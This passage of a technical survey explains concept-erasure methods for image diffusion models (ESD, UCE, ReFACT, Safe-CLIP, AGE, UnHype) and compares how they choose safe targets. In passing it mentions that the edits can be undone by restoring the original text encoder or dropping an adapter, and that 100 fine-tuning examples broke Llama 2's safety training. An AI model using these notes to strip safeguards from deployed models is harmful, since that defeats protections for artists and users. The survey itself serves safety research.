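$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x) = \nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x) - \eta\,\big(\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)\big).$$

At each noise level, a diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient. Substituting the predictions for the gradients gives the value that ESD trains the new network to predict:

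$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. If $\eta$ were zero, ESD would redirect the concept to the empty prompt, which is also where UCE sends "nudity". A positive $\eta$ moves the prediction past the one for the empty prompt, further away from the concept, and ordinary guidance then multiplies the overshoot. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays as it was, sampling with $\alpha = 7.5$ from a model trained with $\eta = 1$ pushes the prediction away from the concept by 7.5 times the concept's own direction. Unlike loss maximisation, ESD gives training a definite value to reach, but nobody chooses what the user will see instead of the concept.

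Training takes 1,000 steps with one example per step. In each step, the network being trained generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name, and the frozen original network predicts the noise twice, once with the name and once without. Because the model generates the images of the concept itself, training doesn't require collecting any.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends mostly on the prompt, and ESD-u trains everything else in the denoising network. When the unwanted concept was Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed some of that style from other artists' pictures, while ESD-x mostly left them unchanged. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five real works. Imitations from the unedited model scored 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16),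 and ESD-x lowered the score to 1.12.

For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues prefer ESD-u, because a model can produce naked bodies from prompts that don't mention nudity. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 134 after the edit. It found them in 417 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers trained it for 150,000 GPU-hours on data filtered to remove explicit images. Raising ESD-u's $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the drop in a classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

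Whole objects were harder to redirect. Over ten classes, the classifier's accuracy on the unwanted object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. When the unwanted object was "church", accuracy on it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and many of the generated buildings lost their crosses but were still churches.

Gandikota and colleagues describe the removal as permanent and say that even users with the weights can't circumvent it. That is true in the sense that the edited model has no filter to switch off. Kumari and colleagues are more cautious about their own method, acknowledging that anyone with the weights can train the concept back in and that even someone without them might find a prompt that still works. If the original model was openly released, downloading it is easier. A company that keeps its weights private and only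 lets people send prompts is much better protected, whichever method it uses.

### Where the knowledge sits

An editor who wants to change as little as possible might first look for the part of the model responsible for the concept. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, did this with causal tracing, a technique already used on language models. They ran Stable Diffusion on a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and saved the output of every layer. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the embedding of "Van Gogh", which removed the style. Finally, they repeated this second run with one layer's saved output restored. If the style returned, they called that layer causal.

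In the denoising network, the causal layers were scattered and varied with the attribute being traced. The first self-attention layer, in which locations in the image exchange information, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Other causal layers were in the residual blocks, which process the image by convolution. Cross-attention layers mostly didn't matter, except for one in the middle of the network that mattered for actions.

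In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the name, was causal for every kind of attribute. Restoring any of the other 23 layers did not bring the image back. In language models, by contrast, Meng and colleagues had traced facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

The weak effect that causal tracing finds in cross-attention need not conflict with the success of TIME and UCE, which edit only cross-attention. Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, so when one of the 16 cross-attention layers gets the clean text, the other 15 still get the corrupted version. A weak effect is to be expected in that case, and it is little evidence about an edit to all 16. Likewise, a text-encoder layer that passes the name's information on to the rest of the encoder would look causal whether or not it stores anything about Van Gogh.

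### Editing the text encoder

Basu and colleagues built DiffQuickFix to edit the one causal layer. It applies TIME's formula to only the matrix that produces the layer's output, so that the last token of the unwanted name gives the output that the safe target's last token used to give. The edit takes less than a second, which they report is a thousand times faster than training the denoising network. Because the edit comes early in the encoder, the later layers work from the altered output, and the words after the name should pick up less of the old concept than they do under UCE. The same edit to later self-attention layers failed. DiffQuickFix removed 50 artists' styles at once, and the average CLIP score between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

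Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, edit a different part of the same encoder. Their purpose is to update facts, for example to make "the President of the United States" produce Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump, but the procedure is a redirection all the same. They choose one feed-forward layer and look for a vector $v^*$ that, as the layer's output at the last token of the phrase, gives the whole prompt the meaning of the destination. Let $E_v(s)$ be the encoder's summary of the prompt $s$ with $v$ inserted, $E(x_1)$ the unedited summary of the destination, and $E(x_2),\dots,E(x_N)$ the summaries of texts to stay away from, such as "Donald Trump" and "A cat". With $d$ the distance between two summaries, ReFACT solves

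$$v^* = \arg\min_v \frac{\exp d\big(E_v(s),E(x_1)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp d\big(E_v(s),E(x_j)\big)}$$

by gradient descent. The fraction is small when the prompt is close to the destination and far from the rest. A closed-form edit then writes $v^*$ into the layer's second matrix, which holds 0.24% of the model's parameters. The search for $v^*$ makes ReFACT slower than TIME, at up to two minutes on one graphics card.

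On TIME's own test set, ReFACT succeeded on 98% of images for the edited prompt and 88% for related prompts, against 83% and 64% for TIME. It also left slightly more of the unrelated prompts unaffected (79% against 76%). ReFACT's lead was much larger on a new set of 100 edits to roles and appearances, but TIME is designed for prompt pairs that share words, and Arad and colleagues had to adapt it to run it on this set. ReFACT's edit from "a cat" to something else carried over to "kitten", which is desirable when redirecting an unwanted concept. However, using ReFACT to add glasses to a celebrity could change the whole face, which TIME preserved better.

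ReFACT worked best in layers 7 and 9 for its two test sets, well away from the single causal layer that Basu and colleagues found. So causal tracing found only one of the places where an edit works. Finding where a concept's information passes through seems to be a different problem from finding where an editor can change it.

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) retrains the encoder to redirect twenty categories of unwanted content, including nudity, violence, drug use and theft. Each unsafe sentence has its own safe target, a harmless sentence about the same scene. To get enough pairs, Poppi and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 to rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones, and 100 examples were enough to break its safety training. An image generator then illustrated the unsafe captions. This produced 165,000 sets, each containing a safe caption and image and an unsafe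 caption and image.

Let $T_0$ be the original text encoder, $T$ the new one, $t_i$ a safe sentence and $t_i'$ its unsafe version. The simplest text terms of the training loss are

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos\big(T(t_i'),T_0(t_i)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos\big(T(t_i),T_0(t_i)\big),$$

where the cosine is largest when two embeddings point the same way. The first term redirects unsafe sentences and the second keeps safe ones in place, just like the two sums in UCE. Training treats CLIP's image encoder in the same way, and further terms match captions with images. Moving so much content has a cost. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, attribute a loss of general accuracy in such models to the fixed safe targets, and recovered up to 8.0% by redirecting unsafe content to the closest safe alternative.

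### Why swapping the encoder undoes the edit

Safe-CLIP keeps the embeddings of safe sentences where they were so that its encoder can replace the original in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any change to the denoising network. Anyone who has the edited model can therefore put the ordinary CLIP encoder back and recover the original model exactly, without training. The same is true of ReFACT and DiffQuickFix, which also leave the denoising network's weights unchanged.

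Anyone who can load the model's files can undo the edits these methods make by putting back the original CLIP encoder. That encoder is public and has many uses besides Stable Diffusion, so they don't need a copy of the original image model. Undoing an edit to the denoising network requires its old weights or some training. Users of a hosted service can't undo either kind of edit.

Basu and colleagues consider a slower attack, in which someone trains only the edited encoder on Van Gogh's paintings and their captions. They expect this could bring the style back because the concept remains in the denoising network. Some of their results support this. After they redirected "Eiffel Tower" to "Taj Mahal", prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. In another test, the right object still appeared when they replaced the whole text with noise in the later cross-attention layers and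 restored one residual block from a clean run.

### Models without cross-attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, differ from earlier Stable Diffusion models in two ways that matter for editing. Both use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. In the straight-line version, a noisy latent is a mixture $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$ of the clean latent $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, and the velocity $v = \epsilon - z_0$ points from the clean latent to the noise. Both also replace the older denoising network with a transformer that processes text and image together. As *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) points out, Flux has no explicit cross-attention module. It joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and applies attention to all of them.

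The change from noise to velocity matters less than it might seem. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its experiments on Flux, on the grounds that ESD works with predicted noise. But solving the mixture for $z_0$ and substituting gives

$$v = \frac{\epsilon - z_t}{1-t}.$$

At a given $z_t$ and $t$, velocity and noise predictions therefore contain the same information on different scales. ESD weights its predictions by $1+\eta$ and $-\eta$, which add up to one, so its rule keeps the same form when $v$ replaces $\epsilon$. EraseAnything, one of the first erasure methods for Flux, adapts ESD in this way, according to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026).

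The joint processing of text and image is a bigger obstacle. The closed-form edit depends on every cross-attention layer receiving the same embeddings at every step. In Flux, attention also updates the text tokens as they pass through the network, adding information from the unfinished image. By the second block, "Van Gogh" no longer has one fixed vector to put into the formula. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* avoids this problem by editing Flux's embedding layers, which process the text before it is combined with the image. The edit still takes only seconds, but it changes less of the network than UCE does in Stable Diffusion because it leaves the attention blocks unchanged.

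EraseAnything trains the attention blocks instead. Even without a cross-attention module, the tokens of a prompt produce recognisable heat maps over the image, and the method adds a loss that suppresses the map at the unwanted concept's tokens. It also uses a contrastive loss, which pulls some representations together and pushes others apart. *EraseAnything++* (2026) extends the approach from Flux to the video model Open-Sora. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as maximising a reward.

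EraseAnything trains a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's frozen original weights. This keeps training practical for a model as large as Flux. If the developers publish the adapter as a separate file, users can undo the edit by leaving it out, so the developers would have to merge it into the weights first. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) corrects the velocity during sampling without changing any weights, so whoever runs the code can remove the correction, just as they could remove a filter.

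### "I don't know" as a safe target

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether fact editors such as MEMIT could be used for unlearning in language models. They replaced the new fact an editor would normally supply with a refusal such as "I don't know". They reasoned that an unlearned model should respond to forgotten material as the base model responds to things it has never seen, and that chat models normally say they don't know when asked about such things.

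They compared five editors with four unlearning methods. The editors included ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit (a successor to MEMIT that restricts its changes to directions that stored knowledge doesn't use) and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory. Two of the unlearning methods were gradient difference, which raises the training loss on the forget set while keeping it low on other data, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answer.

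One test set contained general facts the models had learned in pretraining, 40 of which they had to forget. The other contained made-up contracts that Li and colleagues first taught the models by fine-tuning, with 20 questions whose answers the models had to forget. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply. A good method produces low scores on what the model should forget and high scores on what it should keep. Before unlearning, the models scored 0.82 (Llama 2) and 0.86 (Mistral) on the facts and 1.0 on the contracts.

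| Method | Facts, Llama 2: forget / keep | Facts, Mistral: forget / keep | Contracts, Llama 2: forget / keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 |
| WISE (editor) | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit (editor) | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 |

Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit are strong baselines, especially for pretrained facts. This is right on Llama 2 but less clear on Mistral. They rank methods by adding the keep score to one minus the forget score, so a perfect result gets 2 and a model that either forgets nothing or no longer works gets about 1. On the Mistral facts, gradient difference gets 1.52, AlphaEdit 1.40 and WISE 1.08, though gradient difference has the advantage of training on examples of what to keep. On the contracts, AlphaEdit forgot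 the answers it was meant to forget, but also most of the others.

ROME and MEMIT broke the models when used for many edits. Li and colleagues addressed this by joining several questions into one and editing the combination to a single refusal, which works only because every question can have the same answer. With 80 questions merged into 16, MEMIT scored 1.632 on the Llama 2 facts, almost the same as AlphaEdit's 1.636.

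A low ROUGE score doesn't mean the model refuses. After the edit, AlphaEdit's model sometimes answered with stray tokens such as times of day, which count as forgetting because they don't match the right answer. Letting the model write its own refusal for each question, with the relevant names in it, helped. Rephrasing the questions brought back some answers under every method that had left the model working. AlphaEdit's forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14 and WISE's from 0.28 to 0.46. The main experiments measure only the models' outputs. Li and colleagues name retraining without the forgotten data as the ideal, but they don't compare any edited model with a retrained one.

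A language model can decline to answer, and the user will notice, but an image model has to produce a picture. Even an empty prompt produces one, so every safe target has content of its own. A user who asks for Van Gogh and gets a generic painting may think it is the model's best attempt. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a plausible wrong answer.

The forget set also differs. Li and colleagues could list the 40 questions and, for the contracts, had every document the model had learned from. Nobody has an equivalent set for a style. The editors in their experiments also change the same network that generates the answer, so there is no separate encoder to swap back in.

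## Which safe target should be chosen?

A common choice of safe target is a broader category, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat or "art" for Kelly Mckernan. Another is the empty prompt, which UCE uses for "nudity". The target could also be a sibling from the same category, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer (both spaniels), or something unrelated. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) redirects birds to "a ground" and ships to "a sky". A synonym, such as "waste collection vehicle" for "garbage truck", is the nearest option, but the model would still generate a garbage truck.

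### A distant target needs a bigger edit

For an edit without preserved concepts, the rank-one formula gives the size of the weight change as

$$\|\Delta\|_F = \|W_{old}c^* - W_{old}c\|\cdot\frac{\|c\|}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}.$$

Only the first factor depends on the safe target. This factor is the distance between the layer's old outputs for the target and the unwanted concept. Doubling it doubles both the weight change and how far the edit moves the output for any other concept $x$. The choice of target doesn't affect which concepts move.

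In the earlier three-dimensional example, "painting" at $(0,1,0)$ is 1.41 away from Van Gogh's style at $(1,0,0)$, while his contemporary's style at $(0.6,0,-0.8)$ is 0.89 away. Redirecting Van Gogh to the contemporary instead of to "painting" reduces the weight change from 1.29 to 0.81. Any other concept with an overlap of 0.6 with Van Gogh's style then moves by 0.49 instead of 0.77.

But the phrase "the painter of The Starry Night", at $(0.6,0,0.8)$, is also 0.89 away, so the formula rates the two targets equally, even though one produces somebody else's painting and the other produces a Van Gogh. The distance measures how much disturbance a target causes. It doesn't measure whether the unwanted concept stays visible, which depends on what the rest of the network draws from the new output.

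If a near target overlaps with $c$, the edit also moves the target's own output. The contemporary's output, for example, ends up at $(0.38, 0, -1.24)$. Van Gogh's name would then produce the contemporary's old style, while the contemporary's name would produce something else. Adding the safe target to the preserved concepts counters this.

### Seven kinds of target

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off on real models. They built NetFive, a set of 25 concepts from the ImageNet photo collection, grouped into dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has a lead concept (English springer, garbage truck, French horn, church or cassette player) and four relatives. To find the relatives, they generated 500 images of each lead concept and ran an image classifier on them. "Clumber spaniel"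 was among the classifier's top ten labels for 315 of the 500 English springer images, and "Border collie" for 39.

After each edit removing one concept, the model generated 500 images for each of the 25 concepts. The edit's effect on another concept is the drop, compared with the unedited model, in the share of that concept's images for which the right name was among the classifier's top five guesses.

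The first experiments always used the empty prompt as the safe target. Removing the English springer reduced the share of images that recognisably showed it to zero and lowered the shares for the other dogs considerably, but most concepts in the other groups barely changed. Removing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also had little effect on the 25 concepts. The exceptions were the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells) and the oboe, which every edit damaged. The unedited model drew these two recognisably in only about 60–80% of images, so concepts that the model draws unreliably seem to be easy to damage. The pattern was the same in Stable Diffusion 2.1, except that the projector was affected instead of the oboe.

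How local the damage looks depends partly on the measure. If the classifier gets five guesses, a picture can change quite a lot and still count as correct. When Bui and colleagues counted only the best guess, every edit lowered accuracy on the oboe by more than 30 percentage points. They also acknowledge that edits weakly affect concepts outside the edited concept's own group.

Removing one concept could also hurt a second more than removing the second hurt the first. The formula for closed-form edits would lead us to expect this, because it multiplies the overlap between the two concepts by the distance from the removed concept to its target. The overlap is the same in both directions, but the distance usually differs.

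Bui and colleagues then removed each lead concept using seven targets: a synonym, two siblings, the category above it, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The damage stayed local whatever the target. The synonym caused the least damage but was the worst at removing the concept. The unrelated concepts did about as well as the empty prompt. In all five groups, the other concepts were best preserved when the target was a close sibling, such as when "garbage truck" became "moving van" or "school bus".

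The result for broader categories is more surprising because they are such a common choice. In Bui and colleagues' experiment, redirecting "English springer" to "dog" still harmed the other breeds, although their initial intuition was that it should change the model less than redirecting to "a photo". Categories were also worse at removing the concept. The detection scores were 83% for "garbage truck" redirected to "truck", 91% for "French horn" redirected to "musical instrument horn", and 78% for "cassette player" redirected to "audio device". By Bui and colleagues' definition of the score, "garbage truck" was still among the classifier's five best guesses for 83% of the images, though they call this a small loss. The classifier may account for some of that, because it could easily rank "garbage truck" fourth or fifth for a picture of an ordinary truck.

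### Letting an optimiser choose

Picking siblings by hand takes too long when there are hundreds of unwanted concepts. Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), the method that Bui and colleagues propose, searches for a target while it trains the denoising network. With $\theta$ the old weights and $\theta'$ the new ones, it solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\max_{c^*}\Big[\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c^*)\|^2}_{L_1}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c^*)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c^*)\|^2}_{L_2}\Big].$$

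The minimisation is an ordinary redirection. $L_1$ pulls the prediction for the unwanted concept toward the target, and $L_2$ keeps the target as it was. The maximisation selects the target with the highest combined loss. A synonym scores low on $L_1$ because the model already makes nearly the same prediction for both names. A concept scores high on $L_2$ if the edit has disturbed it, and since edits mostly damage nearby concepts, such a concept is probably closely related to the unwanted one.

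AGE gives each word in a vocabulary a weight and uses the weighted mixture of the words' embeddings as the target, because training can't gradually adjust a choice between separate words. The weights come from Gumbel-Softmax, a function that concentrates them on a few words. In each of 1,000 steps, AGE adjusts the word weights to raise the loss, then adjusts the network to lower it.

$L_1$ alone favours distant targets. $L_2$ and the vocabulary keep the target close, and AGE narrows the vocabulary to the 100 entries whose embeddings are most similar to the unwanted concept's. Someone still has to choose a sensible vocabulary, because the choice greatly affects the results. When AGE drew its targets from the ImageNet class names, the removed object was absent from the classifier's five guesses for 93% of images, and the classifier still recognised the other objects in 94%. When ChatGPT supplied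 100 objects resembling each unwanted one, the figures were 42% and 96%. With that vocabulary, AGE replaced "church" with targets such as "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and churches kept appearing in the images.

The main test used ten ImageNet objects. Each of four runs removed five and checked the other five. In the table, an object is "gone" if it is not among the classifier's top five predictions and "kept" if it is. MACE combines a closed-form edit with a separate adapter for each concept.

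| Method | Removed objects gone | Gone when the prompt uses a synonym | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.4% | 7.5% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 81.6% | 56.1% |
| Kumari and colleagues | 96.8% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| UCE | 100% | 99.2% | 49.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 84.7% | 72.8% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 62.3% | 95.6% |

AGE preserves far more than the others but does worst on synonyms. After it removed the garbage truck and four other objects, prompts such as "trash truck" still gave a recognisable picture of the removed object 38% of the time. This could well be because its safe targets are close to the concepts they replace. An edit moves a synonym only part of the way to the target, and when that distance is short, the move may be too small to make the picture look different.

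UCE's poor score for preservation may reflect how Bui and colleagues ran it. In their test, removing five objects with UCE lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 26.4 to 21.4. Wójcik and colleagues report a comparison in which UCE removed ten objects and still scored 29.5, compared with about 31.3 for the unedited model. AGE's advantage over ESD was also smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where AGE kept 83% of the other objects and ESD kept 75%. AGE removed unwanted artists' styles more thoroughly than UCE, but UCE preserved other artists' styles slightly better.

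### When a distant target does little harm

The argument from distance assumes that the same weight change applies to every prompt. *UnHype* drops this assumption. It trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. For each prompt, the hypernetwork reads the CLIP embedding and produces a LoRA adapter. For an unwanted concept the adapter redirects the image, and for anything else it should be close to zero. The training goal is

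$$\epsilon(c^*) - \gamma\,\big[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(c^*)\big],$$

which is ESD's rule with a safe target in place of the empty prompt. Because of the overshoot, even a fairly close target need not leave the concept visible.

After birds were redirected to "a ground", CLIP recognised a bird in 8.5% of images for "a photo of the bird" and in 11.9% for synonyms. It still recognised the nine other classes in the test, such as cats and trucks, in 98.6% of images. Redirecting ships to "a sky" did more damage, with the other classes recognised in 91.3% of images. An unrelated target can therefore do little damage to other concepts if the edit stays inactive for their prompts, although cats and trucks differ from birds much more than one spaniel differs from another.

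### What the user sees instead

A target can leave other concepts undisturbed and still produce images that answer the prompt poorly. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, give examples from UCE. With "Paris" as the target for "Eiffel Tower", the edited model produced views of the city with no sign that the user had asked for a tower. With "fruit" as the target for "banana", it produced mixed fruit. With "impressionism" as the target for Monet's style, the pictures looked much like the unedited model's, which isn't surprising because Monet is so central to impressionism. The CLIP score for his style fell only from 0.276 to 0.273.

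Fuchi and Takagi say there are no clear guidelines for picking good targets, and their method avoids the choice. It changes the text encoder for a few seconds so that the denoising network does worse on four photographs of the unwanted concept. The concept's name then produces something related, such as another tower for "Eiffel Tower" or a dog for "Snoopy". Nobody controls what the replacement will be, and when they used four generated images instead of photographs, "Eiffel Tower" produced an ordinary building.

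*Differential Vector Erasure* uses a rule to choose the safe target, which should be a broader category containing the unwanted concept or, if there is no obvious category, something similar but clearly distinct. Its list pairs "banana" with "fruit", "chain saw" with "tool" and, less obviously, "parachute" with "cloth". At each sampling step, the method computes one velocity for the safe target and one for the unwanted concept. The difference between them gives the direction toward the safe target. If the velocity for the user's prompt points far enough in the opposite direction, the method adds a push toward the safe target. It first divides the difference by its length, so a more distant target doesn't automatically produce a stronger push.

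The same work also tested whether a language model could choose the targets. The instructions to GPT-5.3 included the rule and examples of bad targets: "pet" for "dog", because a picture of a pet is very likely to show a dog, and "building" for "house", because the two are too similar. Over twelve objects, with 20 images each, the classifier still recognised the unwanted object in 3.3% of images with the human choices and 6.7% with the model's choices. It recognised the other objects about equally often (86.3% and 85.9%).

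The gap amounts to eight images out of 240, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but the individual cases are interesting. Where GPT-5.3 did worse, it had mostly picked a closer target:

| Unwanted concept | Human choice | Still recognised | GPT-5.3's choice | Still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | instrument | 1 of 20 | brass instrument | 5 of 20 |
| Chain saw | tool | 1 of 20 | power tool | 3 of 20 |
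| Church | building | 0 of 20 | temple | 2 of 20 |
| Gas pump | pump | 2 of 20 | vending machine | 0 of 20 |

For the gas pump, GPT-5.3 chose a more distant target and did better. These results are consistent with the good results for siblings in NetFive, because a moving van doesn't look much like a garbage truck, while many brass instruments do look like a French horn. A target that is close in meaning seems to help as long as it looks different from the unwanted concept.

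### When the nearest sibling is also unwanted

A Clumber spaniel is a safe replacement for an English springer because images of Clumber spaniels are uncontroversial. But the nearest sibling of a living artist may be another living artist who also objects to being imitated, and the nearest sibling of a celebrity may be another celebrity who also objects to being depicted.

Removing both siblings in the same edit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the edit redirects artist A to artist B and artist B to "art". The formula sets A's new output to $W_{old}c_B$, the *old* output for B, so A's name produces B's style even though B's name no longer does. AGE has the same problem, because $L_1$ compares the new network with the original one. Its $L_2$ term would also act to preserve artist B while another part of the training acted to remove him.

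Bui and colleagues tested a case where this conflict could arise by removing all 25 NetFive concepts at once, so that every lead concept's four relatives were also unwanted. They then checked whether 75 other concepts were preserved. With the ImageNet vocabulary, which lists all 25 unwanted concepts, AGE removed those concepts in only 66% of images and kept the others in 92%. A small hand-written vocabulary of general words such as "dog", "car" and "instrument" did slightly better, at 69% and 92%. With this vocabulary, dogs remained recognisable in 8% of images instead of 36%, but buildings got worse, at 75% instead of 61%. Using the broader category as the target can therefore help when all the siblings are unwanted, but not reliably.

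Neither term in AGE's objective measures whether a target is harmless. When the unwanted concept was nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy". Bui and colleagues found that these words were close to "nudity" but less close to the names of the most sensitive body parts. The edit worked fairly well, leaving exposed body parts in 1.5% of images, compared with 2.4% for ESD. But a drawing or a person who models can be nude, so an editor would want to check what the unedited text-to-image model generates for a proposed target before using it.

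Wójcik and colleagues choose targets that remove only the objectionable part of a concept. They redirect 100 celebrities to "a man" or "a woman", so the picture still shows a person. A detector then recognised the removed celebrities in 0.5% of images and 100 other celebrities in 86%. For nudity on Stable Diffusion, they redirect "naked man" to "a fully dressed man" and "erotic art" to "decorative art with non-romantic themes", among other pairs. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found 8 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for the unedited model.

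A target that suits one meaning of a word may still be wrong for another. This edit also changed the pictures for "a nude color lipstick on a marble countertop" and "a naked mole rat in a burrow". Both prompts are harmless, and "fully clothed" is not a sensible replacement for anything in them.

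## Does the model stop producing the concept when asked?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly stops producing an object when the edit removes only that object. When a prompt names the removed object, an image classifier rarely finds it in the picture. Removal works less well when the prompt leaves the name out, when one edit covers many concepts, and when the model is larger.

### Single objects

The main evidence for UCE comes from a 2023 test by Gandikota and colleagues on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as tench (a fish), parachute and golf ball. They made ten edited models, each with one class removed and no preserved concepts, and generated 500 images per class. They then classified each image with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and counted only its top prediction.

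| Model | Removed object recognised | Other nine recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |
| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |

UCE also did much better with churches, which ESD-u had largely failed to remove. After UCE, the classifier detected a church in only 8.4% of images. The garbage truck was the only class where ESD-u did better. The cassette player results are weak evidence of success for any method, because the unedited model drew a recognisable one only 15.6% of the time.

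The 79.8% is less reassuring than it looks, because Bui and colleagues found that an edit mostly damages concepts closely related to the removed one, and Imagenette has no closely related classes. For example, the English springer is its only dog and the French horn is its only brass instrument.

Other teams have since run UCE themselves. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it to remove the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, one at a time. On average, CLIP still recognised the removed class in 13.5% of images, down from 98.6%. The rate was 2.4% for cats but 40.3% for airplanes. When Gandikota and colleagues removed all ten Imagenette classes together, accuracy on them fell to 4.0%, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only slightly, from 31.32 to 31.02. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.5% accuracy on the same ten classes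 and a larger drop in the CLIP score, from 31.43 to 29.45.

### Prompts that leave the name out

UCE was less effective at removing nudity. Gandikota and colleagues tested its nudity edit on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a collection of real-world prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 49% fewer images after the edit, compared with 64% fewer for ESD-u.

Many such prompts never mention nudity. A prompt for Venus rising from the sea can still produce it, because the model has learned from paintings that Venus is usually nude. UCE suppresses nudity for this prompt only to the extent that the embedding of "Venus" overlaps with that of "nudity". ESD-u changes the layers outside cross-attention, so it can alter the image regardless of the prompt's wording. It also changes harmless images more. On ordinary captions, the LPIPS distance from the unedited model's images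 was 0.23 for ESD-u and 0.12 for UCE.

Oddly, the reduction grew from 49% to 58% when Gandikota and colleagues combined the nudity edit with edits to artists' styles and professions. They present this as evidence that the edits work well together. The other edits could also have disrupted the model's output for some of the I2P prompts, such as those that name an artist.

The size of the reduction depends a lot on how it is measured. Lu and colleagues counted exposed body parts on the same prompts and found 743 for the unedited model, 182 for UCE and 123 for ESD-u. UCE's reduction was therefore 76%, but armpits, bellies and feet account for two thirds of the 182. Novello and Tonello used only the 142 I2P prompts that concern nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE lowered the share of nude images from 66.9% to 39.4%, a reduction of 41%.

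### How many edits fit in one matrix

A company that honours opt-outs would soon have to remove more than ten artists. To test how far UCE scales, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, removed some and preserved the rest. They then evaluated the edited models on ordinary captions unrelated to the artists.

| Artists removed | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
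| 0 | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

Removing up to 100 artists leaves the images good and still matched to their captions, though they differ more from the unedited model's images with each removal. Removing 500 badly damages the model. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model must retain a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability.

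The formula offers a simpler explanation. Artists' names have a good deal in common, and their embeddings presumably share a component, $s$. Suppose that $n$ unwanted names and $m$ preserved names all contain it. If we ignore everything else about the names, UCE minimises

$$n\,\|Ws - v^*\|^2 + m\,\|Ws - W_{old}s\|^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad Ws = \frac{n\,v^* + m\,W_{old}s}{n+m}.$$

The shared component $s$ moves toward "art" in proportion to the fraction of names being removed. With 100 names to remove and 900 to preserve, it moves a tenth of the way. With 500 of each, it moves halfway, and any ordinary caption that contains some of $s$ moves with it.

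If this is right, the ratio of removed to preserved names matters more than the number removed. A test by Lu and colleagues fits that prediction. When they removed 100 artists and preserved only 100 others, UCE's FID was 77.7, close to the 72.4 for removing 500 and preserving 500, and far above the 15.1 for removing 100 and preserving 900. So the often-quoted limit of about 100 artists holds only when 900 other artists are preserved. Even with ten removals, Gandikota and colleagues had to preserve at least 500 artists before the edit left artists on neither list nearly unchanged.

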